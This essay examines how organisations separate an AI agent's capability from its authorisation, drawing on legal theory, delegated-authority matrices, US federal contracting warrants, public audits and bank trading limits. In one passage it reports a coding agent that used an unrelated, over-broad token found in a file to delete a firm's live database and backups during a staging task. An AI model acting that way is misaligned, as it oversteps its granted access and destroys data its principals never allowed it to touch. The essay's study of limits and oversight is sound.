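# Separating capability from authorisation when specifying what AI agents may do

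## Capability, permission and legal power

An organisation that lets someone act on its behalf must decide what that person may do, which is nearly always less than what the person is able to do. A clerk with a key to the stockroom, for example, is able to carry off the stock but is not allowed to. An actor's *capability* is what it is able to do, given its skill, tools and access. *Authorisation* is the grant of a *permission* to do something, made by someone entitled to grant it. Banks, companies, public bodies and courts have long experience of defining and policing the gap between capability and permission. Companies now face the same gap in software because they give work to *AI agents*, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools, such as a payment system or a command line.

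Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies, and the agent can draw on an account of £200,000. The company is the agent's *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The company allows the agent to pay only approved suppliers, up to £5,000 per invoice and £20,000 per day. The agent's access would let it empty the account in one payment, but doing so within its permissions would take at least ten days.

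An approved supplier now sends an invoice for £12,000. The balance covers the sum, so the agent can pay it unless somebody has built a check into the payment system. The agent does not have permission to pay it, because the invoice is £7,000 over the limit. The facts so far do not settle whether the payment would bind the company, so that the supplier could keep the money and hold the company to the purchase. Much depends on what the company led the supplier to believe, since an agent that lacks permission may still have apparent authority, an appearance of permission for which the principal has to answer.

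The last question is about *legal power*, the standing to change legal relations, for example to bind a company to a contract. Software is not a legal person, so with an AI agent the question is whether the law treats an order the agent places as the company's own act.

### Permission and power in law

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that courts used "right" for several different relations, and sorted them into eight basic conceptions. Two matter most here. A *privilege* is the absence of a duty to do otherwise. Landowners, for example, have the privilege of walking on their land because they owe nobody a duty to stay off it. A permission gives something close to this. A *power* is control over a change in legal relations. Suppose A posts B an offer to sell, for $10,000, land worth $15,000. B can now bind A by dropping a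 letter of acceptance in a mailbox. Hohfeld valued B's position at about $5,000, though the physical act is trivial. He called A's position a *liability*, meaning that someone else can change A's legal situation.

One of Hohfeld's examples separates all three ideas. A landowner, X, has promised Y not to sell to Z. X is physically able to do what a sale requires and has the legal power to transfer the land, but has no privilege, as against Y, of using that power. If X sells to Z anyway, the sale takes effect and X has broken a duty to Y.

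On this analysis, a principal who appoints an agent gives the agent powers and takes on the matching liabilities. Hohfeld thought "authority" an ambiguous word because people use it both for the dealings between principal and agent and for the powers and privileges that result. The purchasing agent's £5,000 limit is part of those dealings, but whether a supplier can enforce a £12,000 order depends on the powers the agent has as a result.

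Giving someone permission also doesn't oblige you to help them, or even to refrain from interfering. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell someone to eat it if he can, but don't promise not to interfere. If they then hold on to the dish, they do not wrong him. Likewise, a company that permits its agent to pay invoices of up to £5,000 can still hold one back to check it.

When an actor oversteps, the law may punish the act or give it no effect. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) drew this distinction in *The Variety of Laws*, the third chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Someone who commits an assault has broken a duty and faces a penalty. Someone who makes a will with too few witnesses has committed no offence, but the will is void, or in legal terms a *nullity*.

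Some theorists had treated nullity as one more kind of punishment. Hart answered that a rule requiring witnesses does not aim to suppress badly witnessed wills as criminal law aims to suppress assaults. He also argued that a criminal law would still set an intelligible standard of conduct without its penalty, whereas no witness rule would remain without nullity, just as football would have no scoring rule if a ball that missed the goal still counted. Kramer (2023), in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, accepts this second argument but thinks Hart overstated the difference in aims, since the law makes contracts void for people who are too young or not of sound mind partly to deter those who would exploit them. That seems right, and it matters for anyone who designs limits, because an employee who knows that a payment will bounce has little reason to attempt it.

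Kramer also notes that Hohfeld's idea of a power is so broad that it covers even a wrongdoer who, by breaking the law, gives the police a power of arrest. Hart's idea was narrower, covering roughly the powers that people normally benefit from having, such as the power to make a contract. Hart's sense is the useful one for delegated work.

An act that exceeds a legal power can also fall between void and valid. Hart described an English county court that had jurisdiction over land only up to an annual value of £100. A judge who made an order about more valuable land committed no offence, but the order was not worthless like the botched will. It stood, and the authorities would enforce it, until a higher court quashed it. The same problem arises under the ultra vires doctrine, which covers acts beyond an institution's legal powers. A payment over the limit is often in a similar position in practice,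 because it stands until somebody notices and gets it reversed.

### The same distinction in computer systems

Computer scientists encountered this problem when they began writing rules for electronic markets in which programs with competing owners deal with one another. In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot described what they called "institutionalised power": under an institution's rules, a designated agent's act can count as something more, as a raised hand counts as a bid at an auction. They borrowed an example from Makinson's *On the formal representation of rights relations* (1986), in which a church instructs a priest not to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. If the priest marries them without the promise, the church may reprimand the priest, but the marriage is still valid. Jones and Sergot added that a priest may be too ill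 to perform a ceremony but still have the institutionalised power to do so.

Artikis and Sergot (2008), in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this into working code for a version of NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital goods. The program keeps separate entries for what each participant *can* do, has the power to do (*pow*) and has permission to do (*per*):

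- A consumer can send a payment order if its balance, with any overdraft, covers the price.
- A merchant has the power to present a quote to anyone in the role of consumer.
- A merchant has permission to present a quote if the consumer asked for one, or if the merchant has so far sent that consumer fewer than ten unsolicited quotes.

An eleventh unsolicited quote therefore breaks the rules but is still valid. The consumer can accept it and form a contract, though the merchant may have to pay a fine. If the designer instead gives merchants the power to quote only on request, merchants are still permitted to send the first ten unsolicited quotes, but no consumer can turn one into a contract. Under another rule, which comes very close to the £12,000 invoice, a consumer who cannot afford a quote has no permission to accept it, yet acceptance still creates a contract and a duty to pay. Artikis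 and Sergot conclude that power and permission have no fixed relationship, so the designer has to choose how they relate for each kind of act.

Their code handles ability differently from permission. It treats a forbidden quote as a violation in an ordinary log, but a log that contains a payment the consumer had no funds to make is inconsistent and cannot be a true record.

| Combination | Everyday case | The purchasing agent |
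|---|---|---|
| Able and permitted | A shop assistant refunds £20 where the shop allows refunds up to £50 | Pays a £3,000 invoice from an approved supplier |
| Able but not permitted | A cleaner with a master key reads the files in a locked office | Pays the £12,000 invoice |
| Permitted but unable | A licensed driver has a flat tyre | Has a £3,000 invoice to pay while the payment system is down |
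| Forbidden yet legally effective | A priest marries a couple against instructions and the marriage stands | Places a £12,000 order that the law treats as the company's own |

An *out-of-scope action* is one that an agent was able but not authorised to take, whether or not it does harm. The £12,000 payment would be out of scope even if the goods were needed and the price was fair.

### What an AI agent consists of

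A human buyer's ability to spend comes from their own skill and the access their employer provides. An AI agent has more separable parts. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude developer Anthropic, lists four: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. Each is both a source of capability and a point where people can exercise control. The agent's access to other systems depends largely on its credentials, which should be considered separately.

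The *model* supplies the skill. It reads the invoice, works out what the supplier is asking for and decides what to do next. A newer model may do more with the same tools and access, so a company can make its agent more capable by accepting an upgrade, without anyone changing a permission.

*Tools* turn decisions into effects. In Anthropic's example of an expense claim, Claude without tools can read the receipt but cannot file it.

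The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes on its actions and may block them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes in the harness the loop that keeps the model working, the management of the information in front of it, and the guardrails. The harness also adds a good deal to what an agent can do. According to Metavert's *Agent Harness*, the software company LangChain raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) points out that some agents revise their own prompts, memory and stored skills as they work. Such an agent can become more capable while its identity and credentials stay the same.

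A company can also write permissions into the harness, with varying force. It might include an instruction to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, but the model could still submit one without flagging it. Or the company might have the harness block the action. Anthropic's own apps let users choose for each action whether Claude may always take it, must ask first, or cannot take it at all.

*Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems check before they carry out a request. The purchasing agent's credential gives it access to the £200,000 account. Confusingly, "capability" in computer security can mean an unforgeable token that carries a permission, in which case the word refers to authorisation, not skill.

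### Why a credential usually allows more than the task needs

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a firm that serves car-rental businesses, and backups of it. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page describes the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's task concerned a staging environment, a test copy of a live system. The agent used a token with broad permissions to delete the data from Railway, which hosted it.

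The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder's account of the incident. The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The founder writes that it worked across Railway's whole interface, including the command that deletes storage volumes, and that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token. By this account, Railway's system received a valid credential, but nobody at PocketOS had allowed the deletion.

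The security rule of *least privilege* holds that an actor should get only the access its task needs. One obstacle is that the issuer may not offer a credential that limited. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026), an article on the site of the database host Prisma, explains that anyone with a Prisma connection string can read and write the entire database, because customers cannot restrict the credential to certain tables or to read-only access. An agent given that credential to look up one supplier's address could also delete every supplier's record.

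Even a well-designed credential may fit the task badly. A bank that checks only the credential and the balance cannot tell whether a payment is within the purchasing agent's permissions, because that depends on the list of approved suppliers and on what the agent has already spent that day. People also tend to create one token for several jobs and leave it in place after the jobs have finished.

Organisations have long tolerated this kind of looseness among their staff. According to Shajari, they could do so because access was never the only restraint on an employee, who also has a supervisor, professional obligations, a reputation and a job to lose, and who can often tell when an action is technically allowed but a bad idea. Some of these restraints can be adapted for software. Separation of duties, for instance, can become a requirement for independent approval. But career incentives do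 not carry over, and Shajari argues that companies cannot assume an agent will show a trusted employee's judgement about exceptional cases. An agent should therefore not be allowed to take an action just because it is able to and has valid access.

### Two ways to hold a boundary

The company can limit its agent to payments of up to £5,000 in two basic ways. It can forbid larger payments and respond to breaches, say by reviewing each day's payments the next morning, recovering the money and reducing the agent's access. Or it can prevent larger payments from taking effect, for instance by having the payment system reject them.

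The NetBill code uses both fines and suspension. A merchant who sends a forbidden quote is fined, but Artikis and Sergot noticed that a merchant with no money could keep sending them without paying. They therefore suspended any merchant that had sent a consumer a hundred unsolicited quotes, which removed its power to present quotes. Fines deter an AI agent even less, because it has no money or career of its own to lose, so the response has to be to change the agent or its access, or to hold a person responsible.

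Removing an act's legal effect is enough only where legal effect is all that anyone wanted from it, as with a will. A void payment may already have left the account, and no court can restore a deleted database by declaring the deletion invalid. So for most of what AI agents do, a check that stops an act from taking effect has to sit in the systems that carry it out. The drawback is that such a check applies the rule exactly as written. A payment system that rejects everything above £5,000 will also reject a £5,200 bill for an emergency boiler repair that any manager would have paid.

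## Delegated-authority matrices

If a company's £5,000 limit blocks a £5,200 boiler bill, somebody must be able to approve the bill, and staff need to know who. Most large organisations record this in a *delegated-authority matrix*, a table that lists the kinds of decision they make, who may make each one, and up to what amount.

In a company, authority starts with the board. The board keeps some decisions, called *reserved matters*, which typically include the annual budget, the purchase or sale of a business and the largest contracts. It delegates the rest to the chief executive, who passes parts of it on to other managers. A *scheme of delegation* records who received what, and the matrix is the part people consult day to day.

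A British government department's authority to spend starts with Parliament, which votes the money and expects the Treasury to control it. The Treasury sends each department a letter setting limits below which it can spend without asking. The department's accounting officer, its most senior official, answers personally to Parliament for the spending and decides how much authority each manager gets. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for public spending, lists delegations among the key decisions that a public body's board has to make and document. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026), which revised the rulebook's chapter on delegation, advises placing authority where people can make the decision most efficiently.

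### A worked example

HM Treasury's standard terms for a delegation include a clear description of each item, its extent (usually a sum of money), the budget that pays for it, the dates on which it takes effect and arrangements for the required annual review. A company's matrix sets out much the same information in columns. It may also require a co-signature, meaning a second person must agree, and it names the next approver, who receives any decision above the limit. Passing a decision up this way is called *escalation*.

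Here is a matrix for the company with the purchasing agent:

| Decision | Post | Limit | Conditions | Co-signature | Next approver | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from an approved supplier and pay the invoice | Purchasing agent | £5,000 per invoice, £20,000 per day | An employee has requested the goods and confirms delivery | None | Purchasing manager | 31 March 2027 |
| Approve a purchase | Purchasing manager | £25,000 | Three quotes if above £10,000 | Head of the team that is paying | Chief executive | 31 December 2027 |
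| Add a supplier to the approved list | Finance director | Any value | Finance staff have checked the firm's identity and bank details | None | Chief executive | 31 December 2027 |
| Approve a purchase | Chief executive | £250,000 | The purchase is in the budget | Finance director | Board | 31 December 2027 |
| Approve a purchase (reserved matter) | Board | No limit | Written business case | Two directors sign the contract | None | When the board changes its reserved matters |

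The agent's permission expires sooner than the managers' because an upgrade to the model may change what the agent can do.

A team leader asks for £4,000 worth of desk chairs from an approved supplier. The agent orders them and pays the invoice once the team leader confirms they have arrived. If the agent has already paid out £17,000 that day, paying for the chairs would bring the total to £21,000, so the agent has to wait until the next day or pass the invoice to the purchasing manager.

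The warehouse then needs £18,000 of shelving, which is below the agent's daily limit but far above its invoice limit. Where two limits cover the same spending, HM Treasury applies the lower one, and a company would be wise to do the same. The agent therefore sends the request to the purchasing manager, who obtains three quotes and the warehouse head's signature. The manager's approval does not raise the agent's limit, so someone in the finance team has to pay the invoice.

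HM Treasury counts a project's cost over its whole life, including VAT, so a cleaning contract that costs £100,000 a year for three years counts as £300,000. It must go to the board, even though the first year's cost is within the chief executive's limit. The Treasury states explicitly that a budget allocation is not approval to spend, so the contract needs approval even if the money is already in the budget. The board can approve it although the agent's account holds only £200,000, because the board can commit the company to payments that fall due over three years.

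### Who may approve

Authority attaches to a post, regardless of who holds it or how skilled anyone else is. If the purchasing manager is on leave, a deputy who knows the suppliers better still cannot approve the shelving unless the company has appointed them acting manager. An old delegation from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) let holders of certain job titles approve unauthorised purchases of up to $100,000 after the event, and left larger ones to a more senior level. Its change log shows that the department removed a facilities director's title from the list in February 1999. Similarly, if a company gives its purchasing agent a better model, the agent's limit stays the same until somebody with the authority to change the matrix raises it.

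The person who requests a purchase should not approve it, since otherwise employees could buy things for themselves. HM Treasury also wants authorisation kept apart from payment, with a record at each step and a check before payment that the goods have arrived. In the example, the agent both orders and pays, so the company relies on the employee who requests the goods and confirms delivery, and on the finance director, who controls the list of suppliers. If the agent could add suppliers to the list itself, a fraudster might get onto it by sending a convincing invoice. A stricter company would have somebody else, or a separate system, release the money.

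*Sub-delegation*, passing on part of a received authority to another actor, needs the consent of whoever granted it. Organisations differ on whether to presume that consent when the grant doesn't mention it. *FAR Overhaul*, a new text of the US government's purchasing rules, makes every authority delegable unless the rules state otherwise. British departments need the Treasury's approval for the limits they give to the public bodies they sponsor, and those limits should generally be no higher than the department's own. The British default suits a matrix better, because whoever set a purchasing manager's limit had that manager in mind and may know nothing about the person or program the manager would pass the authority to.

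### Splitting a purchase

Suppose the head of the warehouse does not want to wait for three quotes and splits the shelving purchase into four requests of £4,500. Each request is below the £5,000 limit, and the £18,000 total is below the £20,000 limit, so the agent can pay for all four on the same day. The supplier could do the same by sending four invoices for one delivery.

To catch this, the company needs a rule that adds linked purchases together. HM Treasury has several such rules. If any part of a project exceeds a limit, the whole project needs approval. If a contract lets a department order more later, the department must count the most it could spend. If costs rise past the limit after work has begun, the department must seek consent for the entire cost, including what it has already spent. *FAR Overhaul* similarly counts the value of every option in a contract.

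Deciding which purchases are linked is difficult. The company could add up everything it buys from one supplier over 30 days and send any total above £5,000 to the purchasing manager. That would catch the shelving, but it would also catch a weekly £1,500 order for the canteen and miss a purchase divided between two suppliers. A better method is to tie every invoice to the employee's original request and apply the limit to the request. Someone could still avoid the limit by splitting the request itself, so the company also needs to look for patterns of split requests afterwards.

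### Contracting officers and their warrants

The US federal government sets out its version of these rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Under Subpart 1.6, authority to make contracts begins with the head of each agency, and only contracting officers may sign contracts for the government. These officers can bind the government "only to the extent of the authority delegated to them". They receive their limits in writing, and the agency must make information about those limits readily available to the public, so a contractor can check them before starting work.

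An agency appoints a contracting officer with a standard form, the Certificate of Appointment, known as a *warrant*. The form lists any limits on the officer's authority beyond those already in law or regulation. The agency can end the appointment by letter, but not retroactively, so ending it does not undo contracts the officer had authority to sign.

These rules separate ability from authority. When choosing a contracting officer, the agency considers the candidate's experience, training, judgement, character and reputation, but a candidate with all of these still cannot sign anything without the warrant. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) uses a certification to show that someone has met the core requirements for education, training and experience, and a separate warrant to appoint a qualified employee as a contracting officer.

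The *contracting officer's representative*, who helps monitor the work under a contract, shows why the separation matters. Representatives need certification, training and experience, and may well understand the work better than the contracting officer does. But under *Subpart 1.6* they have no authority to change the price, quality, quantity, delivery or any other term. Their letter of designation, a copy of which goes to the contractor, states the extent, limits and duration of their authority. It must also state that they cannot delegate that authority and may be personally liable for unauthorised acts.

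For very small purchases, the regulation encourages agencies to let the employees who will use the goods buy them directly. These employees need a written appointment but not a warrant.

### Approval after the event

Suppose a representative on a road project asks the contractor to add a drain for $30,000, and the contractor builds it. Under the regulation, this is an *unauthorized commitment*, an agreement that does not bind the government "solely because" the official who made it had no authority to do so. The word "solely" excludes agreements that also had some other defect.

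The agency may then *ratify* the commitment, which means that an official with the authority to do so approves it afterwards. (Courts have their own rules on ratification in the law of agency.) *Subpart 1.6* allows this only if:

- the government has accepted the goods or services, or has benefited or will benefit in some other way;
- the ratifying official has authority to enter into a contract;
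- the contract would have been proper if an appropriate contracting officer had made it;
- a contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable;
- the contracting officer recommends payment and the agency's lawyers agree, unless its procedures expressly do without their agreement;
- funds are available now and were available when the representative made the commitment;
- the ratification respects any other limits in the agency's procedures.

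The agency must have had money for the drain on the day the representative asked for it, so money that arrives the following year does not count. The decision must also come from an official at least as senior as the chief of the contracting office. Agencies may not use the procedure in a way that encourages staff to make such commitments, which is a risk if approval becomes routine.

The government is now rewriting these rules. In June 2026 the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) announced the first of three sets of proposed rules. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has told its contracting officers to follow the new text of Part 1 instead of the codified text. *FAR Overhaul* keeps the warrant and most of the conditions for ratification, but it drops the condition about agency procedures and requires the lawyers to agree in every case.

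Under the shorter British test, HM Treasury may approve spending retrospectively if it would have agreed to a proper request made on time and if the department is acting to prevent a repeat. The department must submit the same paperwork as it would have for a timely request, which removes one reason for asking late. Where an Act of Parliament requires the Treasury's consent, retrospective approval cannot make the spending lawful.

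If the Treasury refuses, the department must inform the National Audit Office, whose head may qualify the department's accounts, which means stating publicly that something in them is wrong. Queensland Audit Office (2026) reports a similar case in Australia, where the auditor-general qualified the opinion on the Queensland Police Service's accounts because the service had entered a long-term A$116 million lease without first obtaining the necessary approvals.

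Organisations also have to decide whether an unanswered request counts as approved. HM Treasury requires its approval in writing and does not let a department infer consent from the lack of a reply. *FAR Overhaul* lets an agency go ahead with certain requests to depart from the purchasing rules if the council in charge does not answer within five business days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. For spending, the Treasury's rule seems better. It may leave an office without heating while the purchasing manager is on holiday, but under the other rule the agent could pay a fraudulent invoice because the manager was away and did not reply.

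### What auditors find

The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers 26 of the largest government agencies in New South Wales. Between July 2023 and February 2026, their staff made 5.7 million purchasing-card payments worth A$2.3 billion. State policy reserves the cards for payments of up to A$10,000, but the cards evidently worked above that limit, because about 9,350 payments exceeded it, the largest being A$199,330. The payments over the limit made up less than 0.2% of all card payments by number but, at A$137 million, about 6% by value.

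The auditors found intentional invoice splitting at 13 of the 26 agencies. They also describe a grant programme at Transport for NSW that looks similar but is harder to judge. The agency allocated about A$30 million over three rounds without a business case, which state guidance recommends for investments above A$10 million. It had designed each round to stay below that figure. The agency said it ran the programme one round at a time and that demand was higher than expected. That may well be true, which is a good reason to apply an aggregation rule to the total without requiring proof that anyone meant to avoid scrutiny.

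Late approval was common too. The auditors found purchase orders that officials had authorised only after the goods or services arrived. Line managers review purchasing-card payments only after they are made. About 21% of card payments took longer than the recommended 30 days to clear this review, and 1% took more than a year. Some managers had approved personal purchases as official ones. A manager who reviews a payment months later can do little about it, since the agency may no longer be able to dispute the charge.

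Limits also go out of date. Four of the six agencies that the auditors examined closely had no policy requiring regular reviews of whether their card limits were still appropriate. Problems that the auditors had reported before rose from 33% to 42% of all findings in a year, and outdated policies and procedures were among the main ones. One agency, the Department of Customer Service, searches its card data for split payments and for active cards that belong to inactive employees. Like those cards, an out-of-date matrix leaves authority with people who no longer have the job that justified it.

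A purchase can also miss the right approver because someone put it in the wrong category. MeriTalk's *Interior Dept Misclassified $40M in IT Purchases, OIG Finds* reports that the US Interior Department's inspector general reviewed 167 purchases and found that 98, worth nearly $40 million, were linked to requests that staff had wrongly entered as not involving IT. Those purchases never went through the required IT approval. An AI agent that classifies its own purchases could make the same mistake, and a spending limit would not reveal it.

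### Whether money measures risk

A limit in pounds is easy to state and check, and it caps what the company can lose on one ordinary purchase. But approvals above the limit take time and do not always achieve much. HM Treasury's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025) gives the example of the housing ministry, whose limit for day-to-day spending was £10 million in 2023–24. Under that limit, 94% of the ministry's activity needed Treasury approval, which often added six weeks or more, and the Treasury found no evidence that the extra control added value. In 2024 the Cabinet Office received 246 requests to pay temporary staff more than £1,000 a day and approved them all.

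An approver who never refuses anything is probably looking at the wrong cases. A perfect approval rate is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because departments may have held back requests that they expected to fail, and the Cabinet Office did ask for more information in some cases. The Treasury decided to raise the main limits for most departments from 2026–27, and expected this to cut the number of spending decisions that reach its chief secretary, the minister responsible for public spending, by about 55%. It bases the new limits on the size of each department's budget, its record in managing money and delivering results, and the quality of the information it shares. A department's ability therefore affects how much authority it gets, but the Treasury still has to grant that authority. In return for the higher limits, the Treasury will look more closely at departments' internal committees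 and processes (HM Treasury, *Reforms to spending control and accountability framework*, 2026).

Spending limits work less well when a decision that costs little can do great harm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database spent nothing, so no spending limit would have stopped it. HM Treasury deals with this by never delegating authority over spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", however small the sum. Repercussive spending sets a precedent or creates costs elsewhere, as when a small compensation payment leads many other people to claim the same. Whether spending is novel depends on the department, so military equipment is routine for the Ministry of Defence but not for the Department for Transport. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual* has the same exception.

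The exception depends on judgement, and an accounting officer who gets it wrong may find out only from the auditors. The Treasury therefore published a list in April 2026 of spending that always falls under the exception, including tax planning and unusual contract terms that other public bodies might copy. For some kinds of spending, HM Treasury's *Delegated authority guidance expenditure categories subject to specific controls* lets a department use a higher limit for standard cases, but requires it to refer a transaction that fails any of the agreed criteria to the Treasury before making a commitment.

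A company could treat its purchasing agent in the same way. A payment system can check whether a supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment, though it cannot judge whether a purchase is contentious. The company might therefore require the agent to send the purchasing manager any invoice with changed bank details, whatever the amount. It might also require the agent to refer any subscription that would give a supplier access to customer records, because a £40 subscription of that kind could do far more damage than a £4,000 order of chairs.

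## How bank trading limits work

The amount a trader spends is a poor guide to what the bank could lose. A trader who puts €10 million into government bonds that mature next week is unlikely to lose much of it by tomorrow, but one who puts the same sum into shares could easily lose several hundred thousand euros. Traders can also take large risks while spending almost nothing, for example by agreeing today to buy shares next month at a set price. Banks therefore limit the possible loss, which they first have to estimate.

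### From the board to the trader

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulation among the major economies. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) defines a bank's *risk capacity* as the most risk it can take before breaching its capital requirements or other obligations. The bank's *risk appetite* is how much risk it is willing to take within that capacity, and *risk limits* divide the appetite among the bank's businesses. Capacity is like the £200,000 in the purchasing agent's account, and appetite is like the amount the company lets the agent spend.

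Suppose a bank's board decides that it can accept trading losses of up to €300 million in a very bad year. The chief risk officer, who heads a department separate from the traders, works with the chief executive and the chief financial officer to turn this into limits on the estimated loss in a single day:

| Level | One-day limit | Who sets it | Who may raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bank | €30 million | Board, on a proposal from the three officers | Board |
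| Share-trading division | €12 million | Chief risk officer, with the other two officers | The same officers, within the bank's total |
| European shares desk | €2 million | Head of the division, with the risk department's agreement | Chief risk officer, within the division's total |
| One trader | €400,000 | Head of the desk, in the trader's written mandate | Head of the division, with the risk department's agreement, within the desk's total |

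The risk department measures how much of each limit is in use. The FSB's principles assign the limits for the bank and its divisions in roughly this way. The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk*, part of the international rules on bank capital, requires each desk to have defined limits and trader mandates, and requires senior management to review the limits at least once a year. It does not specify who must sign a trader's limit, so the arrangement for the desk and the trader is only one possibility.

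A division can get a higher limit without any change to the bank's overall risk appetite. The FSB suggests taking unused room from another division or reducing another division's risk. JPMorgan Chase has a similar chain for the interest-rate risk in its ordinary banking business. According to its *Management's discussion and analysis*, one of its risk committees sets the limits, the board's risk committee approves them, and a dedicated risk function monitors them.

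Traders should not be the only people who measure their own risk, because they may earn a bonus on the profits, which gives them a reason to understate the risk. Their managers often have the same incentive.

### The main kinds of limit

A trader who owns shares is *long* and gains if the price rises. One who has sold borrowed shares, and will have to buy them back, is *short* and gains if the price falls. Banks use several kinds of limit on such positions:

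- *Permitted products* are the instruments a trader may deal in. A trader in European shares may not buy oil futures, however small the trade.
- A *net position limit* caps the difference between long and short positions.
- A *gross position limit* caps their sum.
- A *sensitivity limit* caps how much a position would lose if one price or rate moved by a set amount. A bond trader might have to stay below a loss of €20,000 for each 0.01 percentage-point rise in interest rates.
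- A *value at risk (VaR) limit* caps an estimate of the loss that a position should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%.
- A *stop-loss limit* caps losses that have already happened. A trader who reaches it must reduce or close the position.
- A *counterparty limit* caps what the bank could lose if a particular trading partner failed to pay.

Sensitivity limits are simple, but losses do not always grow in proportion to the market move. At the end of 2025, JPMorgan Chase estimated that a fall of one percentage point in interest rates would reduce its income from interest and certain fees over the next 12 months by $2.4 billion. By the same estimate, a two-point fall would reduce it by $6.0 billion, two and a half times as much.

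For trading losses, the bank tracks *drawdowns*, which are falls in revenue from the year's highest point. A trader who was €900,000 up for the year in May and is still €500,000 up in June has a drawdown of €400,000. A drawdown limit doesn't depend on a forecast, but it takes effect only after the bank has lost money. In a falling market, the trader may lose much more while trying to sell.

A counterparty limit covers a different risk, which is that the other side of a trade goes bankrupt. Even a trade that is profitable on paper can then lose money. If a contract is worth €8 million to the bank and the other side has handed over €5 million as security, the bank could lose €3 million.

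### Calculating value at risk

For a single position and a single day, the simplest formula is:

VaR = z × σ × V

V is the value of the position, and σ is the standard deviation of its daily returns, which measures how much the price usually moves in a day. z is a number of standard deviations, set higher for rarer losses. If returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and average about zero, a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations should occur on 1% of days.

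Suppose the trader with the €400,000 limit holds €10 million of shares whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%. The VaR is 2.33 × 0.015 × €10,000,000 = €349,500, so the trader is using about 87% of the limit.

If the assumptions hold, the trader will lose more than €349,500 on two or three trading days a year. VaR does not measure how much more, so banks also calculate *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the days that are worse than the VaR. With a normal distribution, expected shortfall is about 14% higher than VaR. The gap is wider in real markets, where extreme days are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Banks also run *stress tests*, which estimate the loss in an imagined crisis. JPMorgan Chase measures these results against limits too.

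VaR also falls when markets are calm. If σ dropped to 1%, the same trader could hold about €17.2 million of shares within the €400,000 limit, and would then have a much larger position when volatility rose again. A cap on the position itself prevents this.

The combined VaR of several traders is usually less than the sum of their individual VaRs, because they rarely all lose money on the same day. If two traders each have a VaR of €300,000 and their results are unrelated, their combined VaR is about €424,000. A desk can therefore give its traders limits that add up to more than its own limit. But positions that are normally unrelated can lose value together in a crisis, and the FSB tells banks to consider such combined effects when they set limits.

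### Net and gross positions

Suppose the trader's €10 million is a net position, the difference between €500 million of long positions and €490 million of recorded short positions in the same shares. The gross position is €990 million. VaR calculated on the net figure is still €349,500, so the trader appears to be using 87% of the limit.

That is correct only if the short positions exist. If someone entered them falsely, the bank really has €500 million at risk, and the VaR is about €17.5 million, nearly 44 times the limit. A trader at the French bank Société Générale hid enormous positions behind fictitious trades of this kind until January 2008. Accurate records can also be misleading. If the long and short positions are in different shares, the bank loses €5 million when the shares the trader owns fall by 1% and the others don't move.

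The position would have breached a gross limit of €50 million in all of these cases. But a gross limit cannot replace the net one, because taking a short position to offset a long one reduces the risk while increasing the gross figure. With only a gross limit, a trader might be unable to offset a risky position.

### What happens after a breach

A trader can exceed a VaR limit without making a trade. Suppose the trader holds €10 million of shares, and the standard deviation of their daily returns rises from 1.5% to 2%. The VaR is then €466,000, which is €66,000 over the limit. The trader has to deal with the breach despite having taken no out-of-scope action.

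The risk department detects the breach when it recalculates the figures overnight. The Basel Committee requires banks to prepare daily reports of exposures, breaches and the action that followed. Banks that trade actively during the day must also report on intraday limits, since a trader could otherwise take a huge position in the morning and close it before the overnight calculation.

The department then notifies the trader, the head of the desk and the head of the division. The FSB expects heads of business to report breaches promptly to the chief risk officer, who must tell the chief executive and the board about a material breach that could take the whole bank beyond its risk appetite. An excess of €66,000 would not normally be reported to the chief executive or the board.

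Next, the trader explains the cause. If the trader knowingly bought more shares than the limit allowed, that was an out-of-scope action and may lead to discipline. If the market moved, nobody is at fault. The cause might also be a wrong price in the system, but someone outside the desk should confirm that, because a trader who wants to keep a position has a reason to blame the data.

The trader can end the breach by selling about €1.4 million of the shares. Alternatively, if the desk has enough unused room, the head of the division and the risk department can agree to a temporary increase, say to €480,000 until the market closes on Friday. They should record the reason, who approved the increase and when it ends. The limit then returns to €400,000 unless they make a new decision. An increase that has no end date, or that managers renew every week, amounts to a higher limit. A bank could reasonably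 require a more senior person to approve a second extension.

### Checks before and after a trade

In this example, the bank calculates VaR after the trade, so the result can lead it to sell the shares or stop the trader from buying more, but cannot prevent the purchase. A *pre-trade check* examines an order before it leaves the firm. It usually relies on quantities a computer can check very quickly, such as the price, the size of the order and the total so far.

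A *hard limit* stops an action, whereas a *soft limit* warns or reports but lets it proceed. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed firms' pre-trade checks in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets that began with a mistaken order at Citigroup. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says traders must not be able to get around a hard limit, including by changing its settings or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA does not count a limit as hard if a trader or the trading desk can override it.

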